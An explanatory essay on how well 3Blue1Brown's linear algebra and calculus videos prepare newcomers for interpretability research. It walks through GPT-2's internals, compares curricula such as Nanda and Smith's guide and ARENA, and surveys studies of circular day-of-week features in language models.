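# 3Blue1Brown's linear algebra and calculus videos as preparation for interpretability research

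## The two video series and the parts of a transformer that matter here

*Essence of Linear Algebra* and *Essence of Calculus* are two free series of animated videos on 3Blue1Brown, the YouTube channel of the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson. The linear algebra series, most of which came out in 2016, covers vectors and matrices. The calculus series, from 2017, covers rates of change and areas. Sanderson made them for students of technical subjects generally, but introductory reading lists for interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, often include them.

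The videos are relevant to interpretability research because they teach operations that language models use. A model turns text into long lists of numbers, then adds, stretches and compares those lists. It is less clear whether pictures in two or three dimensions still hold for lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Judging that requires knowing what the videos contain and what happens inside a model.

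### Sanderson and his two series

Sanderson recalls in *About* that he started making the channel's videos, and the software that animates them, as he was finishing his studies in mathematics and computer science at Stanford. He then worked mostly on multivariable calculus at Khan Academy, a nonprofit that publishes free lessons online. The channel has been his main occupation since the end of 2016.

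Fourteen of the sixteen chapters in 3Blue1Brown's *Linear Algebra* are dated between 6 August and 24 September 2016. Sanderson added chapter 12, on a formula for solving systems of equations, in March 2019 and chapter 15, on a shortcut for computing eigenvalues, in May 2021. A newcomer to interpretability can probably skip these two, since software does that kind of calculation. The running times on the playlist page for 3Blue1Brown's *Essence of linear algebra* add up to about three hours.

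The calculus series came out much faster. In the first video, according to the transcript on Sublearn, Sanderson promised one more video a day for ten days, to make "one binge-watchable set". The lessons in 3Blue1Brown's *Visual introductions to the core ideas of derivatives, integrals, limits and more* are dated 28 April to 7 May 2017, except for the last, which is from May 2018. There are sixteen written lessons but only twelve videos, because some lessons share a video. According to City Tech OpenLab (2024), a class site at a New York college, the lessons on the power rule and on trigonometric derivatives share one. The three lessons on limits also appear to share a video, as do the two on Taylor series. The study guide *Stage 1* puts the twelve videos at roughly three hours, so both series together take about six.

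| No. | Linear algebra series | Calculus series (written lessons) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Vectors | The essence of calculus |
| 2 | Linear combinations, span, basis vectors | The paradox of the derivative |
| 3 | Linear transformations and matrices | Power rule through geometry |
| 4 | Matrix multiplication as composition | Trigonometric derivatives through geometry |
| 5 | Three-dimensional transformations | Chain rule and product rule |
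| 6 | The determinant | Euler's number e |
| 7 | Inverse matrices, column space, null space | Implicit differentiation |
| 8 | Nonsquare matrices | Limits and the definition of derivatives |
| 9 | Dot products and duality | Epsilon-delta definitions of limits |
| 10 | Cross products | L'Hôpital's rule |
| 11 | Cross products as linear transformations | Integration and the fundamental theorem |
| 12 | Cramer's rule (added 2019) | What area has to do with slope |
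| 13 | Change of basis | Higher-order derivatives |
| 14 | Eigenvectors and eigenvalues | Taylor series |
| 15 | A trick for computing eigenvalues (added 2021) | Taylor series, geometric view |
| 16 | Abstract vector spaces | The other way to visualise derivatives (2018) |

Sanderson explains the purpose of the linear algebra series in 3Blue1Brown's *Essence of linear algebra preview*. Students often leave a first course able to compute a determinant or an eigenvalue without knowing what either one represents. He distinguishes numeric understanding, which lets a person do a calculation, from geometric understanding, which lets a person choose the right tool and interpret the result. He imagines a class that learns the sine function only as the infinite sum x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − … and practises plugging in numbers. The students could work out that sin(1) is about 0.84 and still have little idea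 how sine relates to triangles. He thinks many courses emphasise the numeric side too much, especially now that computers do the arithmetic.

His stated goal, though, is to supply the intuitions that make later study productive, "not to teach the entirety of linear algebra". He also hopes that teachers whose courses assume linear algebra will send rusty students to the videos. He presents the series as a companion to further study, although the playlist page calls it a free course. In 3Blue1Brown's *Recommendations* (2020), he says more bluntly that watching videos is passive and that "there really is no substitute for practice" for anyone who wants to retain mathematics, and he then lists places to find problems.

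The calculus series, *The Essence of Calculus* (Sanderson and Bruns, 2017), has a slightly different aim, which is to make readers feel that they "could have invented calculus". Sanderson and Bruns start with the area of a circle. They cut the circle into thin concentric rings and straighten each one out, so that a ring of radius r and thickness dr becomes nearly a rectangle, with area 2πr × dr. Placed side by side, the rectangles nearly fill a triangle, whose area is πR² for a circle of radius R. The error shrinks as the rings get thinner. Throughout, they treat dr as an ordinary small number such as 0.001, where many textbooks would call it "infinitely small".

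### Vectors and matrices in small numbers

The linear algebra series opens with *Vectors, what even are they?*, which gives three answers to its title question. A physics student thinks of a vector as an arrow with a length and a direction. A programmer thinks of an ordered list of numbers, such as (2600, 300000) for a house of 2,600 square feet that costs $300,000. A mathematician accepts anything that one can sensibly add and multiply by a number. Sanderson thinks the subject is useful because it lets people translate between arrows and lists. In a neural network, the computer stores the list, and the arrow helps people think about it. Nobody can draw an arrow in 768 dimensions, but the operations need only arithmetic on lists, which works at any length.

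You **add** two vectors by adding their matching entries, so (1, 2) + (3, −1) = (4, 1). If you draw them as arrows, with the tail of the second on the tip of the first, the sum runs from the tail of the first to the tip of the second. You **scale** a vector by multiplying every entry by the same number. For example, 2 × (1, 2) = (2, 4), an arrow twice as long in the same direction. A negative number also reverses the arrow's direction.

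The **length** of a vector comes from Pythagoras' theorem. For (3, 4) it is √(9 + 16) = 5. For a list of 768 numbers, you likewise square each number, add the squares and take the square root.

The **dot product** takes two vectors with the same number of entries and gives a single number. *Dot products and duality* (Sanderson, Bruns and Schloss, 2016) gives the rule, which is to multiply matching entries and add the results, so (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. Geometrically, the magnitude of the dot product is the length of the first vector times the length of the shadow that the second casts at a right angle onto the line through the first. For example, the dot product of (3, 4) and (2, 1) is 6 + 4 = 10, and (3, 4) has length 5, so the shadow of (2, 1) along it has length 2. The dot product is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in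 broadly opposite directions.

When the dot product of two vectors is zero, the vectors are at a right angle, or orthogonal. For example, (2, 1) · (−1, 2) = −2 + 2 = 0. You can see the right angle in two dimensions, but in 768 dimensions a zero dot product is the definition of orthogonal and the only check available.

A **matrix** is a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. *Linear transformations and matrices* (Sanderson, Bruns and colleagues, 2016) suggests that if any one topic makes the rest of linear algebra understandable, it may be this one. One 3Blue1Brown example uses the matrix with columns (1, −2) and (3, 0). The columns show where the matrix sends the two arrows of length 1 along the axes, which determines where it sends every other vector. For example, it sends (2, 1) to twice the first column plus once the second: (2, −4) + (3, 0) = (5, −4).

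You can also calculate the same output by taking the dot product of the vector with each row: (1, 3) · (2, 1) = 5 and (−2, 0) · (2, 1) = −4. Interpretability researchers need both views, the first of the output as a mixture of columns and the second of each number in the output as a measure of how far the input lines up with one row.

A matrix does not have to be square. One with 64 rows and 768 columns turns a vector of 768 numbers into a vector of 64. A matrix with one row outputs a single number. For example, the matrix (2, −1) sends the vector (3, 2) to 6 − 2 = 4, which is the dot product of (2, −1) and (3, 2).

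The **transpose** of a matrix swaps its rows and columns. The transpose of the matrix above has rows (1, −2) and (3, 0). A column vector becomes a single row, which is why textbooks often write the dot product of v and w as vᵀw, with a raised T for the transpose. A matrix can move from one side of a dot product to the other if it is transposed, so (Mv) · w always equals v · (Mᵀw). With M as above, v = (2, 1) and w = (1, 1), the left side is (5, −4) · (1, 1) = 1 and the right side is (2, 1) · (−1, 3) = 1.

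### Inside a transformer

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. GPT-2 small, the smallest model in a family OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example. It is very weak by today's standards, but researchers have studied it a great deal because it has the same basic parts as its successors and runs on a laptop.

The model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It stores a vector of 768 numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary. For each token in the text, it looks up the stored vector and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the **residual stream**, the vector at each token position that every later layer adds its output to.

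GPT-2 small has twelve blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. Each layer computes a vector from the residual stream and adds it back to the stream. The final vector at a given position is therefore the sum of 26 vectors: one for the token, one for the position, twelve from attention layers and twelve from MLP layers. The first chapter of the linear algebra series shows vector addition as arrows laid tip to tail, and the same picture applies to these 26 vectors in 768 dimensions.

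Attention layers move information between positions. Each layer has twelve **attention heads** that work in parallel, each using vectors of 64 numbers (12 × 64 = 768). A head does the following.

1. It multiplies the vector at every position by three matrices of 64 rows and 768 columns. This gives each position three short vectors, which go by the names query, key and value.
2. For the position in question, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including its own, and divides by 8, the square root of 64. These are the attention scores.
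3. It turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, with a function called softmax. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.
4. It forms the weighted average of the values, and a fourth matrix turns this average of 64 numbers back into a vector of 768, which goes into the residual stream.

An **MLP layer** (for "multilayer perceptron") works on each position separately. One matrix turns the position's 768 numbers into 3,072. A fixed function then acts on each number separately, leaving large positive ones almost unchanged and pushing large negative ones to nearly zero. A second matrix turns the 3,072 numbers back into 768. Each matrix step also adds a constant vector learned in training. Without the function between them, the two matrix steps could be replaced by one, and the layer could do much less.

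A **normalisation** step before each layer acts on the layer's copy of the stream and leaves the stream unchanged. It subtracts the average of the 768 numbers from each of them, then divides by their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. For example, the vector (1, 1, 5, 5) has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). The vector (2, 2, 10, 10) is twice as long but gives the same result. The layer therefore receives almost no information about the stream's length, only about its direction. After normalising, the model stretches and shifts each coordinate by amounts fixed in training.

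After the last block, the model normalises the vector once more. It then takes the dot product of the result with the stored vector for each token in the vocabulary, the same vector that represents the token at the input. This gives 50,257 scores, which softmax turns into probabilities for the next token.

Someone who has watched the linear algebra series can follow most of this, with two cautions. First, the
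 matrices that take a vector into or out of a head, or into or out of the middle of an MLP layer, are all nonsquare, and the chapter on nonsquare matrices is the shortest in the series, at under four and a half minutes. Second, and more seriously, softmax, the curve in the MLP layers and normalisation are not linear. Doubling their input does not simply double their output, and no single matrix can stand in for them, so the series describes the steps between them very well but not the whole network.

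### Activations and features

The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training sets them, and after that they stay the same for every text. An **activation**, by contrast, is the list of numbers that the network computes at one place for one input, treated as a vector. The residual stream at the fifth token after the third block is an activation, and so are the 3,072 numbers in the middle of an MLP layer. For a sentence of ten tokens, the residual stream of GPT-2 small has 250 states, counting the start and the result of each of the 24 layers at each token. Each state is a vector of 768 numbers.

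A **feature** is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is French". The features in an activation are not labeled, and whether a single coordinate means anything by itself depends on whether the axes in that part of the network are special. Interpretability researchers try to learn which features a network represents in its activations, and how its weights compute those features and use them to produce the output.

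## Why interpretability curricula recommend the videos

*A Barebones Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability Prerequisites*, by Neel Nanda and Jess Smith, gives the plainest recommendation of the linear algebra series. Nanda is an interpretability researcher who also mentors newcomers. He and Smith wrote the guide because they think people badly overestimate what they must know before starting mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that explains a network's behaviour by its internal workings.

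For linear algebra, Nanda and Smith offer a choice between 3Blue1Brown's videos and *Linear Algebra Done Right*, a proof-based university textbook by Sheldon Axler. The videos take about three hours, while the book can easily take a semester. But both emphasize what a matrix does to vectors over how to calculate with it, and their list strongly favors that approach.

### What Nanda and Smith ask for

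Readers of interpretability curricula are meant to understand four ideas "deeply & intuitively". One is a **basis**, a set of vectors that you can scale and add to make every vector in the space, each in exactly one way. The usual basis for the plane is (1, 0) and (0, 1), but (1, 1) and (1, −1) also form a basis.

Changing basis means describing the same vector with different numbers. For example, the vector (3, 1) equals 2 × (1, 1) plus 1 × (1, −1), so its coordinates in the basis made up of (1, 1) and (1, −1) are 2 and 1.

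Nanda and Smith also want readers to see that a vector space is a geometric object that need not have a **canonical basis**, a standard set of axes that everyone should use. Because a computer stores an activation as numbers along some set of axes, people can easily assume that each number must mean something.

The last core idea is that a matrix is a **linear map**. It maps vectors from one space to another, or within the same space, and preserves addition and scaling.

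They then list three topics as a bonus:

- the **singular value decomposition** (SVD), which factors any matrix into a rotation or reflection, a stretch along the axes and a second rotation or reflection
- **orthogonal matrices**, which rotate or reflect space and so keep all lengths and angles
- **eigenvectors**, the vectors that a matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and **eigenvalues**, the factors by which it does so

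The calculus they ask for is gradients, the chain rule and an intuition for backpropagation, the method for calculating how much each weight in a network contributed to its error. They name no source for these topics, so of the two series, their guide supports only the one on linear algebra.

Besides mathematics, the curricula's prerequisites include Python, some practice with PyTorch (the usual software for building neural networks) and, above all, a thorough grasp of the transformer. Nanda's test of that grasp is to write GPT-2 from scratch in a template notebook that checks the code.

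### How much of the list the videos cover

| Topic in Nanda and Smith's list | Where the videos treat it | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | Linear algebra, chapter 2 | Covered |
| Change of basis | Linear algebra, chapter 13 | Covered |
| Vector space without a canonical basis | Linear algebra, chapters 13 and 16 | Touched on |
| Matrix as a linear map | Linear algebra, chapters 3, 4, 5 and 8 | Covered, mostly for square matrices |
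| SVD | None | Absent |
| Orthogonal matrices | No chapter, though rotations serve as examples | Touched on |
| Eigenvalues and eigenvectors | Linear algebra, chapters 14 and 15 | Covered |
| Gradients | None | Absent |
| Chain rule | Calculus, lesson 5 | Covered for one variable |
| Backpropagation | None | Absent |
| Probability | None | Absent |

The series covers the core ideas well. It is weaker on the "between two vector spaces" part of Nanda and Smith's description of a matrix. Chapters 3 to 5 stay within a single space, first the plane and then three dimensions. Only chapter 8, which is very short, covers maps between spaces of different dimensions, the kind that attention heads use.

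The same problem affects the bonus topics. A matrix maps each of its eigenvectors to a multiple of itself, so the input and output must be in the same space. A matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns therefore has no eigenvectors, but it does have an SVD, as every matrix does. The series teaches eigenvectors and not the SVD, although the SVD applies to more of the matrices in a transformer. Axler's book covers both.

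The calculus series leaves a larger gap. It teaches the chain rule for one quantity that depends on another, which depends on a third. If y changes three times as fast as x, and z changes twice as fast as y, then z changes six times as fast as x. In a network, one weight can affect many numbers in later layers, and each of those affects the final error. You have to multiply the rates along each path and add up the results. A **gradient** lists these totals for all the weights. The principle is the same, but most learners would need help getting from the one-variable case to this method.

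Neither series covers probability, but Nanda and Smith ask for random variables, expected values, standard deviations, the normal distribution, the central limit theorem and log likelihood. Log likelihood is hard to avoid because language models are trained to increase it. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.5 in one place and 0.25 in another. The probability of getting both right is 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The log likelihood is the natural logarithm of 0.125, about −2.08, which is also the sum of the logarithms of the two probabilities, −0.69 and −1.39. Adding logarithms is easier than multiplying thousands of small probabilities, and better predictions bring the total closer to zero.

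### How Nanda's advice has changed

Nanda and Smith describe a 2022 lecture by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as new, so their guide probably dates from about then. In a comment on the forum copy, Nanda tells a reader that a later guide he wrote is a better place to start and has more on transformers.

Nanda's fullest advice, *How to Become a Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher* (September 2025), still recommends the linear algebra series to newcomers but no longer recommends Axler's book. Linear algebra is now the only mathematics he marks as essential. He covers probability, information theory, optimisation and vector calculus in a single line, advising readers to learn the parts that matter for transformers.

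He has also changed the list of topics he wants readers to check they understand. Change of basis is still on it, but eigenvalues are not. The SVD, previously a bonus topic, is now on the main list, and readers should also understand why it works. He has added the difference between low-rank and full-rank matrices, where **rank** is the number of dimensions left after a matrix acts on a space. Chapter 7 of the series covers rank along with column space and null space, so viewers will be prepared for that topic. The series is now the only linear algebra source he names, but it doesn't cover the SVD.

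Part of Nanda's answer is to learn with a language model at hand. He suggests giving it *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, an Anthropic paper on the algebra of small transformers, and asking it for exercises. Readers can also explain a concept in their own words and ask the model for criticism. That could fill the gap left by the videos, although a beginner won't always notice when the model is wrong. Nanda recommends checking one model's answers against another's.

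His view of the field has changed more than his reading list. He once hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer a whole model into a form people can understand, but he now thinks that dream is "basically doomed" and prefers to look for partial understanding that is useful for safety. Beginners probably need slightly less mathematics as a result, since several of the techniques he now prioritizes work directly on activations and don't require tracing the combined effect of many weight matrices.

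One of his exercises shows the level of mathematics involved. The student has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs them through a small model such as GPT-2 small, and averages the activations for each group. The student then subtracts the sad average from the happy one, adds the resulting vector to the residual stream while the small model generates text, and checks whether the text becomes happier. The exercise only requires adding, subtracting and scaling vectors, which the first chapter of the linear algebra series covers, and most of the difficulty is in the code.

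### What ARENA asks for

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a four-to-five-week course in London that trains people for technical work in AI safety. In the second week, which covers transformers and interpretability, students build their own GPT-2. In its call for September 2025, ARENA asks for people who code well in Python and have "some knowledge of the maths needed for modern AI", specifically linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA repeats this requirement word for word in its calls for January, May and October 2026.

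A few weeks before the program starts, ARENA sends accepted applicants reading and exercises on PyTorch, einops (a tool for rearranging arrays of numbers) and "some linear algebra". According to the October 2026 call, this takes about eight hours. None of the four calls mentions 3Blue1Brown or any other mathematics course, so they are no evidence that ARENA recommends the videos.

ARENA allows eight hours for three topics, which suggests how much linear algebra it expects people to need. That leaves time for a refresher about as long as the video series, with much of it spent on exercises. But ARENA picks around 30 people through a coding test and an interview, and many of them probably know the subject already, so eight hours is a poor guide to what a complete beginner would need. The optional first week also teaches backpropagation, the largest gap in the calculus series, so students can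 learn it after they arrive.

Nanda links the videos to ARENA in his 2025 guide, where he recommends the linear algebra series for the mathematics and ARENA's free tutorials for the coding.

### The cost in hours

The videos are free, and a newcomer can watch both series in a weekend. The organisers of ML Safety Scholars, an online course that ran in 2022, suggest more demanding preparation. They "highly recommend" that students who haven't studied linear algebra learn some before the course starts, and they list full university courses from Georgia Tech, UT Austin and MIT. The Georgia Tech course has four parts, the last of which covers orthogonality and the SVD. The organisers also see value in taking the subject several times, because different teachers emphasise different things.

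For calculus, the curricula suggest Khan Academy's multivariable course, which covers gradients. Sanderson used to work on multivariable calculus at Khan Academy, so the course is an obvious next step for viewers who like his style.

ML Safety Scholars had different aims from Nanda's, so this is not a direct disagreement with him. Its students spent the first five weeks on machine learning and deep learning, with graded assignments from university courses, and covered interpretability only briefly, in week seven. The courses were also optional preparation. Still, a student who finished the Georgia Tech course, unlike one who watched the videos, would have covered all of Nanda and Smith's linear algebra list and solved many problems.

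Preparation therefore takes longer than the three hours of watching. Sanderson says that nothing replaces practice, and other curricula include it. ThinkingBeyond's *Maths for AI*, for example, pairs the calculus series with a review and practice problems, and suggests it to people who already know one-variable calculus as a way to deepen their intuition. ThinkingBeyond also tells students who are short of time to skip integration, and the ML Safety Scholars organisers consider integrals less important too, so a newcomer to interpretability can probably leave lessons 11 and 12 of the calculus series for later.

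3Blue1Brown's series on neural networks takes less time to watch than its linear algebra and calculus series. It makes up most of MIT's *Week 0*, the optional preparation for a reading group on AI alignment. *Week 0* takes about two hours and, according to the organisers, is enough for someone to explain how networks train and how a transformer is put together. The organisers do not assign the linear algebra series. Their group aims for conceptual understanding and does no hands-on research, so its members never have to work out what a particular matrix does. Advice to "watch 3Blue1Brown" can therefore refer to different series, and newcomers may need to ask which one the speaker means.

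### Matrices as maps

The better argument for the linear algebra series is that it treats a matrix as something that moves vectors around. On a page for deep learning students, however, Illinois Wesleyan University describes 3Blue1Brown's geometric approach as good for a linear algebra course but "less relevant to our uses". It mainly recommends two articles from the website BetterExplained and a chapter of an online textbook with PyTorch code. It wants students to learn about vectors, matrices, their basic operations, and tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions.

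This is a reasonable choice for building a network. Someone who codes an attention head has to give each matrix the right number of rows and columns, or the program stops with an error, and thinking about matrices spatially doesn't help much with that.

An interpretability researcher wants to know other things about a head's matrix, such as which information in the residual stream it picks up and which it ignores. A map from 768 dimensions to 64 must send at least 704 independent directions to zero, so the head cannot use whatever the stream holds along them. This is much easier to see by picturing the matrix squashing a large space into a small one than by looking at a grid of 49,152 numbers. The page's objection is therefore sound for students who want to build and train networks, but much weaker for people who want to explain them.

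Even so, the page includes the series as optional material. It suggests the first four videos, which run from vectors to matrix multiplication, and "maybe chapter 8", which covers nonsquare matrices in the current numbering. These chapters cover matrices as maps. An interpretability student would also need at least chapter 9, on dot products, and chapter 13, on change of basis.

### The fear of over-preparing

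Nanda and Smith also recommend something short because they worry that people will never stop preparing. They tell readers who have the basics to "just jump in". In 2025 Nanda told newcomers to spend at most a month on all the basics together, including the coding and the main techniques. He says people with an academic bent often read papers for months before they write any code. He argues that once newcomers have a project, they will notice what they are missing and go back to learn it with a better idea of why it matters.

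Nanda bases this advice on his experience mentoring many beginners, but he doesn't compare those who prepared a lot with those who prepared a little. The argument also depends on people noticing what they are missing. Students will notice if they don't know the SVD, because the term will turn up in a paper and they will have to look it up. They are less likely to notice if they don't know that a space may have no canonical basis. They can pick out one of the 768 numbers in an activation, find a few texts that make it large and conclude that it stands for a feature. The code will run, and nothing will show them that the choice of axes may have been arbitrary. Gaps of this second kind are the ones to close before starting, and Nanda and Smith deserve credit for choosing four core ideas that mostly address them.

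How much preparation is enough also depends on the kind of work. *Study Guide*, a post for students drawn to theoretical alignment research, begins by warning that researchers give "wildly different recommendations", which usually match their own paths.

Some interpretability research requires far more mathematics than anyone could learn from six hours of video. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small nonprofit that looks for mathematical methods of explaining what networks do, such as estimating a network's average output from its weights without running it on many samples. It takes on newcomers through MATS, a programme that pairs them with research mentors. The essential requirements in MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* include mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate mathematics major at a top-20 university. According to another version of the page, physics and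 computer science backgrounds at a similar level also qualify.

Most interpretability projects require much less, and people can keep learning after they start. MATS mentions that participants in earlier years ran their own linear algebra study groups after the programme had accepted them and they had research to do.

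## Vectors: when a feature is a direction and when it is not

The linear algebra series opens with three views of a vector: an arrow, a list of numbers, and anything one can sensibly add and scale. An activation fits the list view best, because its numbers form a vector whatever the text is about. Researchers usually picture a feature as an arrow, because they expect a network to represent a property such as "this text is French" as one direction in the space of activations.

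You need the mathematician's view to tell whether that picture is right, although 3Blue1Brown suggests that beginners can ignore it until later in the series. You can add any two lists of 768 numbers, but the sum of the arrows for "French" and "formal" may not match what the network produces for formal French text. If it does match, adding the features makes sense too. Otherwise, the activation is still a vector, but the arrows are misleading.

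### Addition and scaling

The **linear representation hypothesis** is the idea that features do add and scale like arrows. It grew out of older work on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gave roughly "queen". Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, tries to pin the idea down in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He concedes that his team's earlier definition ran together two claims: that each feature has a single direction, and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He now uses "linear" only for the mathematical behaviour, which has two parts:

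- **Composition as addition:** a network represents several features at once by the sum of their vectors.
- **Intensity as scaling:** a network represents a stronger feature by a longer vector that points the same way.

Suppose a tiny network has activations of two numbers, with "French" along (0.6, 0.8) and "formal" along (−0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. A text with a French strength of 3 and a formality of 1 should produce 3 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (−0.8, 0.6) = (1, 3). The dot product of (1, 3) with the French direction is 3, and with the formal direction it is 1, even though neither number in the activation stands for French or formality by itself.

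Length along a direction can represent a feature's strength even though normalisation removes most of the information about the residual stream's overall length. If only the French part doubles, the whole vector turns towards the French direction, and later layers can detect the turn. They lose the information only if every feature grows by the same factor.

Features don't have to add or scale like vectors just because activations are vectors. A network could represent mild anger as (1, 0) and fury as (0, 1). Scaling fails here because the vector for fury is not a multiple of the vector for mild anger. The network could also represent French as (1, 0), formal as (0, 1) and formal French as (−1, −1). Addition fails here because French and formal sum to (1, 1). The MLP layers are not linear, so they could in principle learn to decode representations like these.

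Some networks use a vector's size, not its direction, to encode which token it stands for. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes gated recurrent networks (an older design that reads text one step at a time) that store a sequence this way, in layers like an onion.

There is still good reason to expect linear features in transformers, because most of the steps are matrix multiplications. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) argues that such steps distort features on fixed directions very little, so training may favour these features. Researchers have also found single vectors that predict sentiment, gender, truthfulness and refusal, and intervening along these vectors changes the model's behaviour. Even so, the same paper calls the claim that all features are universal, separate directions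 "almost certainly false". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes this strong claim from the weaker one that only some features are directions. It warns that evidence for one feature does not carry over to another, so researchers have to check each feature separately.

### Days of the week in a circle

The best-known exception to "one feature, one direction" is in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024), which looks for features that need two or more dimensions. These are dimensions of the feature, not of the activation. The two are easy to confuse, and the forum post *One dimensional vs multi dimensional features* describes making this mistake by taking "one-dimensional" to refer to the 768 numbers in a GPT-2 small activation.

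A feature that seems to need two dimensions may be two simpler features. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it splits into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude are roughly independent, so a two-dimensional map of places is reducible. Breeds of dog are reducible because a token usually names only one breed. A feature that no rotation and shift can split this way is irreducible. Real data rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues score how close a feature comes to meeting them.

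Engels and colleagues searched for irreducible features with sparse autoencoders, tools that learn to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored and plotted the results. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found three groups that form circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century, each in order. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively, out of 1,000 groups on the combined score. They also found circles for days and months in Mistral 7B, an open model with about seven billion weights.

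You can work out the geometry by hand. If you place the seven days at equal steps around a circle of radius 1, starting with Monday at (1, 0), each step is a turn of 360° ÷ 7, or about 51°.

| Day | Position on the circle | Reading along a line tilted by 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | (1.00, 0.00) | 0.98 |
| Tuesday | (0.62, 0.78) | 0.75 |
| Wednesday | (−0.22, 0.97) | −0.05 |
| Thursday | (−0.90, 0.43) | −0.81 |
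| Friday | (−0.90, −0.43) | −0.96 |
| Saturday | (−0.22, −0.97) | −0.39 |
| Sunday | (0.62, −0.78) | 0.48 |

If you keep only the first coordinate, you can't tell Tuesday from Sunday, Wednesday from Saturday or Thursday from Friday. The tilted line separates all seven days but puts them in the order Monday, Tuesday, Sunday, Wednesday, Saturday, Thursday, Friday. Every other line also mixes days from the two sides of the circle, because the reading falls along one side and rises along the other. If you instead spaced the days along a line from Monday to Sunday, those two neighbouring days would be the furthest apart.

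Two dimensions are enough, though. The vectors for Monday and Tuesday form a basis for the plane. For example, multiplying Tuesday's vector by 1.25 and then subtracting Monday's gives Wednesday's, up to rounding.

Placing the days of the week on a circle also makes it easy to add days. Moving two days ahead is a turn of about 103°, and the same rotation matrix works for every starting day. On a line numbered from 1 (Monday) to 7 (Sunday), adding 2 to Sunday gives 9, which doesn't correspond to any day.

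Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles. They gave three models 49 prompts about weekdays, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts right, and Mistral 7B got 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, about what guessing would give, so a circle in a model's activations does not mean that the model can use it.

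In the two models that could do the task, the researchers intervened on the token that names the day or month. They took the five directions along which activations varied most and fitted a matrix that maps coordinates along those directions to positions on a circle. They then replaced the position for, say, Monday with the one for Thursday and set the rest of the activation at that token to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a Thursday prompt. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle in Mistral, the angle determined the answer.

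The researchers chose the circle for that test and fitted it to the labels, so they ran another test with the plane that the sparse autoencoder had found in layer 8 of Mistral. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. The fitted circle gave −2.58 and the autoencoder's plane gave −2.01. When they reused both in layer 6, the fitted circle had almost no effect (0.029) while the autoencoder's plane gave −2.32, so the plane is probably closer to what the model uses.

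Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable features of this kind. They don't know whether such features are rare or their method misses them.

### How a model adds six months to August

These interventions show that the model uses the circle to identify which day or month the question is about. They do not show that it finds the answer by rotating the circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B instead uses the same addition as in any other sum. Asked for the month six months after August, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February.

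As evidence, they took the part of the layer 18 activation that carries the answer to a question about months and put it into a plain addition prompt. In over 60% of cases the model then output the expected sum, such as 14, or sometimes that sum plus 100. It never output a month. They could detect the circle at the input month's token in every layer, but could not reliably detect it at the final token, where the model works out the answer, until layers 22 to 25.

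The model does use circles for the sum itself, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, not every 12. A circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. The result of Engels and colleagues therefore holds for the input but not for the arithmetic, which shows that a structure can suit a calculation perfectly without the model using it there.

### Between Monday and Tuesday

Olah suggests a test for whether the days of the week form one two-dimensional feature or seven ordinary features that happen to lie in a plane. If the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, then points between the days have meaning, which favours a single feature. Engels and colleagues found a hint of this in Mistral, where "very early" moved a day's activation towards the previous day and "very late" moved it towards the next.

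More evidence seemed to come from Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*. They moved activations in Llama 3.1 8B from one day to another in 50 small steps, either straight across the circle or along a smooth curve through all seven days. The model's answer moved through the days in order along the curve, but jumped between days that are not neighbours on the straight path. A straight path causes trouble because it can pass through points far from every day. In the table, for example, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), which is close to the centre.

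For questions about ages, which lie on an open curve, the change in the model's output had a correlation of 0.999 with distance along the curve but only 0.36 with straight-line distance. For weekdays the two correlations were much closer, at 0.99 and 0.89.

But Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that nothing meaningful lies between the days. Wurgaft and colleagues had intervened in layer 28, close to the output. When Gupta and colleagues intervened in layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. They also reproduced the effect of time of day, but clock times moved a day's activation by at most 6.30° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far as clock times did.

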